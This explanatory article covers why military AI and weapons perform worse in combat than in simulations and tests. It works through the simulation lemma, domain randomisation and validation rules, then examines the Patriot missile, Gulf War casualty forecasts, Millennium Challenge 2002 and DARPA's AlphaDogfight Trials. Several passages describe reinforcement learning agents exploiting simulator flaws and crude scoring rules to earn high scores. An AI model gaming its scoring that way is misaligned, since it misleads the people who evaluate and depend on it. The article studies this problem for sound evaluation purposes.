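# Gaps between simulated and real-world performance in military AI evaluations

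## What simulations, tests and exercises measure

Military AI is software that does work in war that people used to do. It flies fighter aircraft, guides strike drones and uncrewed boats, picks out targets in camera images and drafts battle plans. In some experiments, it plays the part of a government in an imaginary crisis. Armed forces need to know how well such software will work in combat before they depend on it, but most of the evidence comes from computer simulations, flights over test ranges, training exercises and demonstrations for officials and the press. Results tend to change when a system moves from one of these settings to another, and again when an enemy tries to defeat it. Weapons buyers have to allow for these changes, as do rival governments, which watch the same demonstrations and have to guess what they would face in a war.

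### From the simulator to the battlefield

A simulation runs a model of something forward in time. The word usually means a computer program that calculates what machines, sensors and people would do. A flight simulator calculates the motion of an aircraft, and a combat model calculates the outcome of fighting from assumed rules and data, such as the chance that one missile destroys one tank. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the US Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing, also counts military exercises and wargames as simulations in the broadest sense. In a wargame, people or AI models make the decisions of the opposing sides. In a crisis game, the players may choose from an escalation ladder, a ranked list of actions that runs from concession to all-out nuclear war. Simulated battles cost little, hurt nobody and can run thousands of times, but they contain only what a programmer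 or analyst put into them, including the enemy.

A live test is a trial of real hardware under controlled conditions. It involves real physics and real sensors, so wings can flex, lenses can fog and radio links can drop out. Much of the test may still be simulated, since a real aircraft can manoeuvre against an opponent that exists only in a computer, or simulate firing a missile that stays on the rail. The engineers also choose the day, the weather and the target, and the operators may well work for the manufacturer.

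An operational test measures whether representative personnel can carry out a mission with the system in conditions meant to resemble combat. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) contrasts this with developmental testing, in which engineers check a design against its technical specification and make sure it is safe to fly. A drone can meet its full specification and still fail when a soldier with two weeks' training operates it.

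Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an initial operational test, and an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count as one. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) also rejected simulation as a substitute for operational testing. However, the Pentagon office that oversees these tests lost staff in 2025, and *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the cuts had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures cited in the *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. The testing office has also removed all its public reports from its website, according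 to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), so outsiders have less evidence for checking a manufacturer's figures.

An exercise is a training event in which units use their equipment together against a mock enemy. Unlike a test of one system, it includes other units, crowded radio frequencies and opponents who can think, although those opponents still follow the safety rules and the timetable. Because the purpose is training, the organisers may not collect the data an evaluator would want.

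Combat adds an enemy who is free to choose when and where to fight, who shoots back, and who studies each new weapon to defeat the next one. Much of that effort goes into electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation and sensors.

### Two gaps

Write $S$ for a system's performance in simulation, $L$ for its performance in live tests or exercises, and $C$ for its performance in combat. The total shortfall splits into two parts:

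$$S - C = (S - L) + (L - C)$$

The term $S-L$ is the sim-to-real gap and $L-C$ is the test-to-combat gap. In an invented example, a drone hits its target in 90% of simulated attacks, 75% of attacks on a test range and 40% of attacks in war. The sim-to-real gap is then 15 percentage points and the test-to-combat gap is 35, for a total shortfall of 50.

This algebra works only if the three figures measure the same thing, and with weapons they very often don't. A hit rate is the share of attempts that strike the target, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. If a unit launches ten drones, six reach the target area and three hit, the hit rate is 30% of launches or 50% of arrivals. Someone who compares the rate per arrival on the test range with the rate per launch at the front will find a 20-point gap even if the drones perform identically in both places.

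The split also depends on how hard the live test was. On a calm range with no jamming, a system may perform almost exactly as the simulator predicted, leaving a sim-to-real gap close to zero. The shortfall will then appear later, as a test-to-combat gap. A small sim-to-real gap is therefore good evidence that the simulator's physics are accurate, but rather weak evidence of how the system will perform in war.

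### Where a simulator goes wrong

Simplified physics is the most familiar source of error in simulations. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists friction, air resistance and changing light among the things simulators commonly idealise. Programmers leave such details out because they are hard to measure or slow to compute, and each usually seems minor.

Simulated sensor data are typically clean, and Liu and David point out that adding artificial noise rarely reproduces real operating conditions, which include rare events and odd failures. Delay matters as much as noise. A drone diving at 40 metres per second covers 8 metres during a lag of 0.2 seconds, so software that learned to steer on instantaneous images will steer towards the wrong place. Simulators can also misrepresent time in a subtler way. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*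 (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that act in turns during training, while on a real network events keep arriving between actions and don't always arrive in order.

Simulations also have to model the enemy, whose behaviour, unlike friction, has no fixed value to measure because it depends on what the enemy has learned about the system. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, notes that it is often impossible to model an adversary's real-world behaviour precisely. Hicks and colleagues expect the same problem in cyber defence, where agents trained against simplistic or predictable attackers learn brittle defences that transfer poorly. They add that an agent trained on a network without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks by methods that would also cut off normal traffic. A 
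military parallel is a targeting system trained on roads with no civilian lorries. The paper by Hicks and colleagues catalogues known hazards based on the judgement of 25 specialists at a workshop, and does not measure how large those hazards are.

Even if a simulation models the physics and the enemy perfectly, its scoring rule can be wrong. In a typical rule for network defence, given by Hicks and colleagues, the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a machine, loses 1 for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for leaving things alone. Whether the agent ends up cautious or drastic depends on the ratios between those numbers, which a designer picked. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes more generally that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its operational performance. A program that correctly labels 95% of the vehicles in photographs can be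 of little use to a gunner if the 5% it gets wrong are mostly the camouflaged ones.

Finally, the results depend on which scenarios are chosen. Suppose a system succeeds in 95% of attacks without jamming and 40% of attacks with it. The same system in the same simulator would average 89.5% if nine in ten scenarios had no jamming, but 45.5% if nine in ten had it. No list of scenarios is complete. The National Academies say it is certain that AI models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data, and DSIAC gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast.

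### Why training finds the errors

Many of the systems that fly or fight in simulators are reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the highest score. Training selects behaviour only by its score, so if a mistake in the simulator makes some behaviour score well, the agent will learn it as readily as real skill. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) explains that a learning algorithm will exploit flaws in a physics model whenever doing so improves the simulated result, and that the resulting behaviour can damage a real robot.

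If aircraft in a flight simulator lose slightly less speed in hard turns than they should, human pilots might still use it for years without harm, because they fly it the way they fly a real aircraft. But an agent that plays millions of rounds will discover that it loses little speed in hard turns and build its whole style of fighting on them. AI pilots that learn in a dogfight simulator are therefore obvious candidates for this problem. Errors that look small on average can matter a great deal, because training steers the agent towards the situations where those errors give it an advantage.

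A related effect inflates the score of whichever agent comes out on top. Let $\theta$ stand for one way of setting up the agent, $J(\theta)$ for its average score over all the conditions it might plausibly meet, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ for its average score over the $n$ simulated versions of the world that the developers actually ran. Muratore and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] \;\geq\; \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

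On average, the best simulated score is at least as high as the best score that any agent could truly achieve. The difference is called the simulation optimisation bias. It arises even when errors in the simulated worlds lower scores as often as they raise them, because choosing the highest score selects agents whose scores the errors happened to raise. Running more simulated worlds reduces the bias.

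A simple example illustrates the size of the effect, with luck in place of simulator settings. If 100 agents each have a 50% chance of winning any fight, and each fights 100 times, chance alone will spread their win rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best agent will typically win about 62 or 63% of its fights. If the developers then run that agent through 100 new fights, its win rate will drop back to around 50%.

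That rerun is a sensible precaution. The Department of Defense's manual for testing AI systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), similarly requires testers to hold back an independent set of data that the developers never see. But a rerun in the same simulator rules out only luck. If the agent wins because the simulator makes hard turns too easy, it will keep winning in new simulated fights, and only a comparison with real flight will reveal the mistake.

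### How small errors add up

A drone strike succeeds only if every step works: the drone must launch, reach the area, find the target, keep it in view, and hit it with a warhead that explodes. If each of these five steps succeeds in 95% of the attempts that reach it, the whole strike succeeds $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds $0.70^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time, so a 25-point drop at each step becomes a 60-point drop overall. If one step falls to 30%, perhaps because of jamming, and the other four stay at 95%, the strike succeeds 24% of the time. A demonstration that starts with the drone already in sight of its target skips the first three steps and measures only the last two.

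Errors in a simulator accumulate in a similar way, and reinforcement learning has a standard result about how fast, the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Take one fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and run it both in reality and in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose that at each step the simulator's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that its probabilities for what happens next, summed over all the possibilities, are wrong by at most $\epsilon_T$. A discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that the task has an effective length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Then the real value $V$ and the simulated value $\hat{V}$ of the policy satisfy

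$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effect of scoring errors on a simulation's result grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the effect of errors in modelling the physics or the enemy grows with the square of the length. An early modelling error changes the situation at every later step, which can make the score at each of those steps wrong too.

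*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler bound for a task of $H$ steps in which only a final hit or miss counts. If the simulator misplaces a share $\epsilon$ of the probability at each step, the real and simulated hit rates differ by at most $\min(1, H\epsilon)$. With a 1% error per step, a simulated hit rate could be off by as much as 20 percentage points after 20 steps. After 100 steps the bound is 100 points, so it no longer limits the possible error.

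These formulas overstate the danger, partly because, as Lobel and Parr observe, the usual proof adds new probability error at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated outcomes, and show that at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$ of it remains after $H$ steps. For 100 steps at 1% that is 37%, so the worst possible error is 63 percentage points. They also prove that their bound on a policy's value cannot be improved, by constructing a worst case. In one model the system stays in a good state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state.

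Most control systems can recover from errors because they have feedback. An autopilot measures where the aircraft is and steers it back on course. Suppose that gusts missing from the simulator give a drone a 1% chance per step of being knocked off course, and that the autopilot has a 50% chance per step of recovering. The drone is then off course about $0.01/(0.01+0.5)$ of the time, or 2%, whether the flight lasts 100 steps or 10,000. Without any recovery, the probability of being off course would reach 63% after 100 steps. The lemma's bound can therefore be very loose for ordinary flying, and results from a long flight in a slightly inaccurate simulator may still hold in the real world.

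The lemma's bound is tighter for combat, because a drone that has crashed or lost its only link to the operator doesn't recover, and the enemy is trying to cause such failures. Nobody can measure the per-step error for an enemy's future behaviour, so the lemma explains how a shortfall in combat can grow large but can't be used to calculate its size.

### Domain randomisation

Developers who can't make a simulator exactly match reality can use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and conditions during training so that the agent tolerates differences from the real world. If friction changes in every round, for example, the agent can't gain much by relying on any single incorrect value. Liu and David distinguish visual randomisation, which changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which changes masses, friction and contact forces.

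Muratore and colleagues trained controllers entirely in randomised simulators, and the controllers worked without further training on two real laboratory devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Some theory also supports this method. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the set of simulators, the loss from training this way grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer, which is a much more favourable result than the simulation lemma.

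Domain randomisation is limited by the range of variation the designer chooses. The analysis by Muratore and colleagues assumes that the real device comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. That is reasonable for a pole on a cart, whose mass and friction surely lie within generous limits. Designers can also randomise an enemy's tactics, but only among tactics that someone has thought of, and a new kind of jammer may lie outside every range in the simulator. Domain randomisation is therefore mainly a remedy for the sim-to-real gap.

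### Validation

Validation is the process of checking whether a simulator represents reality well enough for a stated use. The last four words carry most of the meaning. A simulator might be good enough for comparing two autopilots in level flight and useless for estimating how many aircraft survive an air defence system. (Verification, which sounds similar, checks only that the program matches its designers' specification. A program can implement a false assumption flawlessly.)

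The detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). Evaluators have to state the range of conditions over which they checked the simulator, because it may be valid under some and not others. They may not validate it with the same data that its developers used to build or fit it, because matching that data wouldn't show that the simulator works on new cases. They also have to separate uncertainty caused by random variation from uncertainty caused by a constant error in the model. More simulated runs reduce only the first kind, so the result of a million runs can be precise but wrong.

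Testers are meant to predict a result in the simulator, run the live test, compare the two, correct the simulator, and then repeat the process. Statisticians can also use a few live results to adjust a large number of simulated ones. Both methods need live data from conditions close to those of interest, and under the manual's guidance, testers should keep extrapolation to a minimum. If there are no live data, the Department of Defense may have to reject the simulator for that use.

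The Department of Defense's testing rules also have a gap for some kinds of AI. Its manual on testing AI systems concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, as most image classifiers do. The department expressly excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore doesn't cover AI fighter pilots that learn by trial and error or language models that play wargames.

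Even a complete manual would not solve the harder problem, which is the shortage of live results to check a simulator against. The Department of Defense's main reasons for using simulation in operational testing include enemy weapons that testers can't obtain and battles too large or dangerous to stage. Those cases also have the fewest live results.

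## How earlier combat models and weapon tests compared with war

War eventually supplies some of the live results that testers lack, and analysts can compare them with what the tests and models had led people to expect. The comparison is difficult because armies keep poor records while fighting. Two of the best-studied cases come from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

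### The Patriot missile

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first deployed in 1985 to shoot down aircraft. In the Gulf War, it had to stop Scuds, the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Critics of missile defence often quote a pre-war record of 17 intercepts in 17 tests. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of how Patriot would perform in the war, because the Army went to war with a changed system against a new target.

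*Operation Desert Storm*, Richard Davis's 1992 testimony to Congress for GAO, describes how the Army adapted the Patriot missile system to Iraq's Scuds. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had only three PAC-2 missiles, the only version with a fuse and warhead designed to destroy an incoming warhead. Iraq's extended-range Scud flew at about 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second, faster than the Soviet missiles Patriot's designers had planned for, which flew at 1,600 to 1,800. The Army and its main contractor adapted the software to the faster target in less than a week, then changed it twice more after the fighting began.

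One fault appeared only with long use. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) examined the failure at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a binary approximation of 0.1, which was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its clock was off by

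$$3.6\times10^{6} \times 9.5\times10^{-8} \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud travels roughly 700 metres in that time, and the radar searched for it in the wrong part of the sky. After four hours of operation, the same fault would have caused an error of less than 30 metres, so a test lasting an afternoon could easily have missed the fault.

The official figures for Patriot's success fell as people examined them. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. A year later the Army's project manager claimed success against about 70% of Scuds (over 80% in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel). In its next assessment, the Army claimed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in 52% of engagements. Definitions of success also differed. The project manager counted Scuds that Patriot had supposedly pushed off course as successes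 and left out any damage from falling fuel tanks. According to project officials, the Israelis treated any explosion on the ground as a failure.

The evidence behind the 70% figure was poor. Richard Davis traced part of it to a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which some Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Another part came from a draft report by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, often reaching sites after troops had filled in the craters. The laboratory assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air unless someone had found damage on the ground, even though some units hadn't looked for any.

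GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), a report with the same main title as the testimony, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a Scud recovered with Patriot fragments in it, in only about 9% of cases. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as tracking data showing a Patriot passing close to its target. GAO's summary is unclear about what the 9% is a share of. One sentence refers to launches, which would mean about 14 kills from the 159 missiles fired. Another refers to engagements that the Army had scored as warhead kills, which would mean about two. If the 9% is a share of all engagements, and there were 46, it would mean about four.

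Under either reading, the 9% measures how much good evidence survived, not the hit rate. Patriot may have destroyed warheads that nobody found. But some of the Army's evidence could have arisen without Patriot, since Scuds that no Patriot had engaged sometimes broke up in flight and landed as duds.

Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, looked for better evidence in television footage. He presented this evidence to Congress in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), and Lewis and Postol published a fuller analysis in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993). They saw many misses and a few hits that left the warhead intact, but no clear case of a destroyed warhead.

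There were two main replies. GAO (1992) reported that experts from universities, industry and government considered the footage unreliable for counting hits, partly because flat, poor-quality images don't show how far apart two missiles are. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two of them from Patriot's manufacturer Raytheon, argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Postol and Lewis had defined success so strictly that their method was virtually guaranteed to find 100% failure.

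*Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed both sides and found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and what the videos show. It also judged that the usual objections to the videos were wrong, irrelevant or too small to matter for most of the engagements on tape. That makes a low success rate much more likely than a high one, though nobody can say whether Patriot destroyed no warheads or several. If the 17-for-17 test record is right, Patriot's success rate was 48 percentage points lower in combat than in tests even by the Army's figure of 52%, and the gap could have been close to 100 points.

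GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) concluded that many post-war claims about weapons other than Patriot, including the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs, were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

### Casualty forecasts before the ground war

Forecasts of American losses erred in the other direction. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Trevor Dupuy's work of building combat models from records of past battles, reviews them in *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). In December 1990, medical planners at US Central Command expected 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 dead. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a combat model to estimate 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, with 1,049 to 4,136 killed. Barry Posen of MIT used casualty rates from earlier wars to estimate 4,000 to 10,000 casualties.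 The political scientist John Mearsheimer, who relied on his judgement of the two armies rather than a formal model, expected fewer than 1,000 deaths.

The United States had 148 people killed in action and 467 wounded. The low end of Epstein's range for deaths was about seven times the actual number, and the forecaster who didn't use a model came closest.

A very simple combat model shows how such errors can arise. In the equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side destroys the other at a rate proportional to its own surviving numbers. If two equal forces of size $N$ fight until the defender is wiped out, and each attacker is $k$ times as effective as each defender, the attacker's losses are

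$$N\left(1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{k}}\right).$$

The attacker loses 42% of its force with $k=1.5$, 18% with $k=3$, about 5% with $k=10$ and 0.5% with $k=100$. The result depends almost entirely on $k$, which nobody can measure before the war. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a paper from the research institute RAND, makes the same point about real models. Historically, raw force ratios have had no relationship to the outcome of battles. Analysts can explain past results by adjusting for terrain, preparation, organisation and training, but they may not know the right adjustments in advance, so the models are sometimes better at describing battles afterwards than at predicting them.

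In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) rejects the two usual explanations for the high real value of $k$, American technology and Iraqi weakness and low morale. Technology alone can't explain why US Marines with older tanks also lost very few people. Iraqi weakness alone is not enough either, because some Republican Guard units stood and fought.

His own explanation is that technology and a large difference in skill multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi crews put tanks behind piles of sand that neither hid nor protected them, and failed to post sentries far enough forward to give warning. Against an attacker with older technology, those mistakes might have led to moderate losses. American crews with thermal sights and powerful guns could see the tanks, hit them at long range and shoot straight through the sand. A well-trained defender would have made far fewer mistakes for attackers with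 the same technology to exploit.

Suppose that better technology alone would halve an attacker's losses, and that better skill alone would do the same. A model that treats the two as independent will predict that an army with both suffers a quarter of the usual losses. If they reinforce each other, the true figure might be a twentieth. Analysts can't detect this error in data from earlier wars unless one side in some of those wars had a large lead in both technology and skill.

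Biddle tested his argument on a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a tank battle in the Iraqi desert, by changing one factor at a time. American losses rose both when he took away the technology and when he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes. This supports his argument that the two factors worked together to keep losses low, but he was explaining one war after its result was known, and the reruns also depend on a simulation. His argument also implies that the low losses of 1991 could not show what would happen against a skilled enemy. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military writers missed this and mainly drew lessons about technology and joint operations.

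### Millennium Challenge 2002

An exercise can at least supply a competent enemy by putting a clever person in charge of the other side. The US Joint Forces Command did this in 2002 in Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million, involved 13,500 people and linked 42 simulation programs to live manoeuvres at nine sites. Blue, an American force of the year 2007, faced Red, a rogue general in a Gulf state. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead Red.

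Van Riper decided that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so he struck first. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes how he avoided American eavesdropping. Couriers carried sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Red then fired missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, by the Washington Post journalist Nate Jones, reports that nineteen American ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes.

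The controllers reduced the number of ships destroyed to four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that they worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. They also changed the night-time rules so that only Blue could start a fight. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to Red's forces. Red had to switch on air defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and later the controllers scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue lacked the forces to take. They refused requests to use chemical weapons. Van Riper concluded that nobody should judge Blue's new methods by results after 29 July, because Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win.

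Kernan answered Van Riper at a press briefing that September, which the Department of Defense published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Millennium Challenge was primarily an experiment, built around an exercise scenario, and that Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. His defence is sometimes wrongly summarised as a claim that it was a training event. The command wanted to see how a headquarters would plan and share information during a whole campaign, and had transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing zones with chemicals, real troops would have missed their only chance to practise the landings. Kernan had promised "free play" before the event, and told reporters he wished he hadn't used the phrase.

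He also gave a reason to distrust Red's victory. The live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, so Blue's ships were within sight of the shore when they would normally have been over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences, which had kept firing at civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report contains a partial check on the losses. A retired naval officer recalculated them after learning that the model had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by those missiles, only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, survived. His recalculation didn't address the fleet's position or surface-launched missiles.

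The model also overstated Blue's strength. Blue fired 67 more interceptors of one type than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's apparent success in missile defence.

Controllers often revive lost units so that an exercise can continue, and doing so here was reasonable because 13,500 people were waiting. But it was a mistake to treat the later, scripted fighting as evidence about combat. In its final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date."

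The most solid finding was that Blue's staff failed to see that Red was about to strike, even though they were using a new intelligence method that was supposed to reveal such plans. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, could see both sides, so he knew the strike was coming and watched Blue's staff miss it. The ships' positions had little to do with that failure.

Millennium Challenge can't show a gap between testing and combat, because the United States never fought the campaign it simulated. Jones sees the exercise as a warning of the difficulties American forces met in Iraq from 2003. The resemblance is loose, since Iraq didn't sink an American fleet and the worst of those difficulties came from an insurgency on land.

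### The "base of sand"

Davis and Blumenthal were worried about combat models well before the Gulf War. They drafted their paper in March 1990, after a workshop with other professional modelers, and updated it in February 1991, just before the ground war. They wrote that the models stood on a "base of sand" because the Pentagon was spending heavily on faster computers and networked wargames but very little on finding out whether the underlying assumptions were true.

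For earlier combat models, analysts put great effort into listing each side's units but little into collecting evidence about how units fight. Detailed models could predict casualty rates far higher than any in history. When NATO asked in 1989 for the smallest force that could hold its front, the estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the analysts who presented them didn't initially mention the disagreement.

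A military organisation might accept a new model because it produced the same results as the old one faster, or because it made a favoured weapon look good. Officers also learned false lessons from the models. Some wargames divided the map into large hexagons with average terrain, which taught players that certain passable regions were impassable. In November 1990, when Washington was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts were using models designed almost exclusively to study American defence.

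This criticism dates back to at least the 1970s. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a 1975 RAND study by John Stockfisch that called for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work. In 1980 GAO described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "relatively primitive".

Later attempts at validation have been modest. In the 1990s the Dupuy Institute ran its own model on battalion-sized battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. The first run of each battle used the unadjusted model and assumed that both sides' soldiers were equally effective. The institute then used the real outcome to work out how effective each side must have been, and ran the battle again with that figure. Only the first run is a fair test, because the second takes a crucial input from the outcome it is supposed to predict.

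Forecasts made before a war are better evidence, but there are very few. The Dupuy Institute counts three successes of its own, for the Gulf War, Bosnia and Iraq, but is cautious about what they prove. If any knowledgeable expert would be right two-thirds of the time, the chance of three correct forecasts is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. The institute has also complained that little effort followed the errors of 1991, and that the US Army had no approved tool or formal method for estimating casualties. In 2018, the analysts Alt, Morey and Larimer published a partly critical rebuttal of the institute's account of the "base of sand" problem.

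### Exploration and prediction

Davis and Blumenthal thought the Pentagon should keep using models, but for exploration rather than as "answer machines." A prediction states what will happen, such as 3,000 casualties, and turns out right or wrong when the war comes. In exploration, an analyst changes the assumptions to see which of them matter and what might go wrong. The Lanchester formula could not predict American losses in 1991 because nobody knew $k$. By running it with every value from 1.5 to 100, however, a planner could learn that losses might be severe or trivial, and that information about the training of Iraqi crews would be more useful than a better count of Iraqi tanks.

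Millennium Challenge was useful in the same way until the controllers took over Red. Its first days revealed a kind of attack that Blue's staff hadn't anticipated, which was worth knowing even if the number of ships sunk was wrong. A crisis wargame played by language models may likewise reveal a dangerous sequence of moves without showing how often real governments would follow it.

A model used for exploration can be less accurate than one used for prediction, but it must still represent the factors that matter. Davis and Blumenthal complained that many models gave attackers too little credit for surprise and rapid manoeuvre. An analyst could run such a model many times without finding a surprise attack that works. Varying the assumptions also produces a range of answers, which is a problem for officials who want a single one. *Modeling for Campaign Analysis* (Hillestad, Bennett and Moore,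 1996), another RAND study, recommended teaching decision-makers the limits of these models and opening the models to critical peer review. Nearly two decades after his paper with Blumenthal, Paul Davis was still urging modellers to take uncertainty seriously from the outset in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010), and he found that common practice in their organisations still went against this.

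## AI fighter pilots, from simulated dogfights to flight tests

An AI fighter pilot works out its own tactics over millions of simulated fights, so it can learn the simulator's mistakes along with real skill. Patriot's software and the Gulf War combat models instead followed rules that people had written. The main public examples of AI fighter pilots come from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. ACE's agents fought in a simulator in 2020 and were flying a real jet by December 2022.

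### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The programme opened with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software flew simulated F-16s in dogfights, which are fights close enough for the pilots to see each other. DARPA chose eight teams from entries that ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. The final lasted three days in August 2020. On the first day, the teams' agents fought programs from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which had built the simulator. On the second day, the agents fought one another, and the top four entered a knockout tournament with 20 fights per round. Heron Systems' agent won the tournament and beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to nil.

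Lockheed Martin's agent came second. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it and how it also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. They include the simulator's rules, which largely explain both results.

The agent received a description of the fight and set the aircraft's controls fifty times per simulated second. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react, long enough for the agent to make about ten decisions. The description included the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. The simulator also supplied the opponent's remaining health, but Lockheed's team didn't pass that on to its agent. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and had to look for the opponent, though an icon pointed towards it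 when it was out of view.

The guns fired no simulated shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}.$$

If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, an opponent 1,000 feet away does 0.8 damage per second and destroys it in 1.25 seconds. Destroying it takes 2.5 seconds from 2,000 feet away and 25 seconds from 2,900 feet. An aircraft also lost if it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

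Pope and colleagues call this a high-fidelity simulation, which is fair for the aerodynamics, but the gun model was much cruder. The formula leaves out the shells' flight time, which forces a real pilot to aim at where the target will be. It also leaves out scatter and limited ammunition. The cone is only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16, so the rules favoured whoever could hold the nose very steady on a target whose position they knew exactly.

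### Why head-on attacks paid

Fighter pilots normally try to get behind an opponent so that it can't shoot back. Lockheed's agent contained three separately trained programs and a fourth that switched among them ten times a second. One of the three also tried to settle behind its target. The other two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

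The damage formula shows what a head-on attack was worth. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and one keeps its nose on the other from 3,000 feet down to 500. The total damage it does is

$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000}\frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1250}{v}.$$

An aircraft can therefore destroy its opponent in a single pass at any closing speed up to 1,250 feet per second, or about 425 miles per hour for each aircraft. The last stretch, from 800 to 500 feet, is 12% of the distance but accounts for 23% of the damage.

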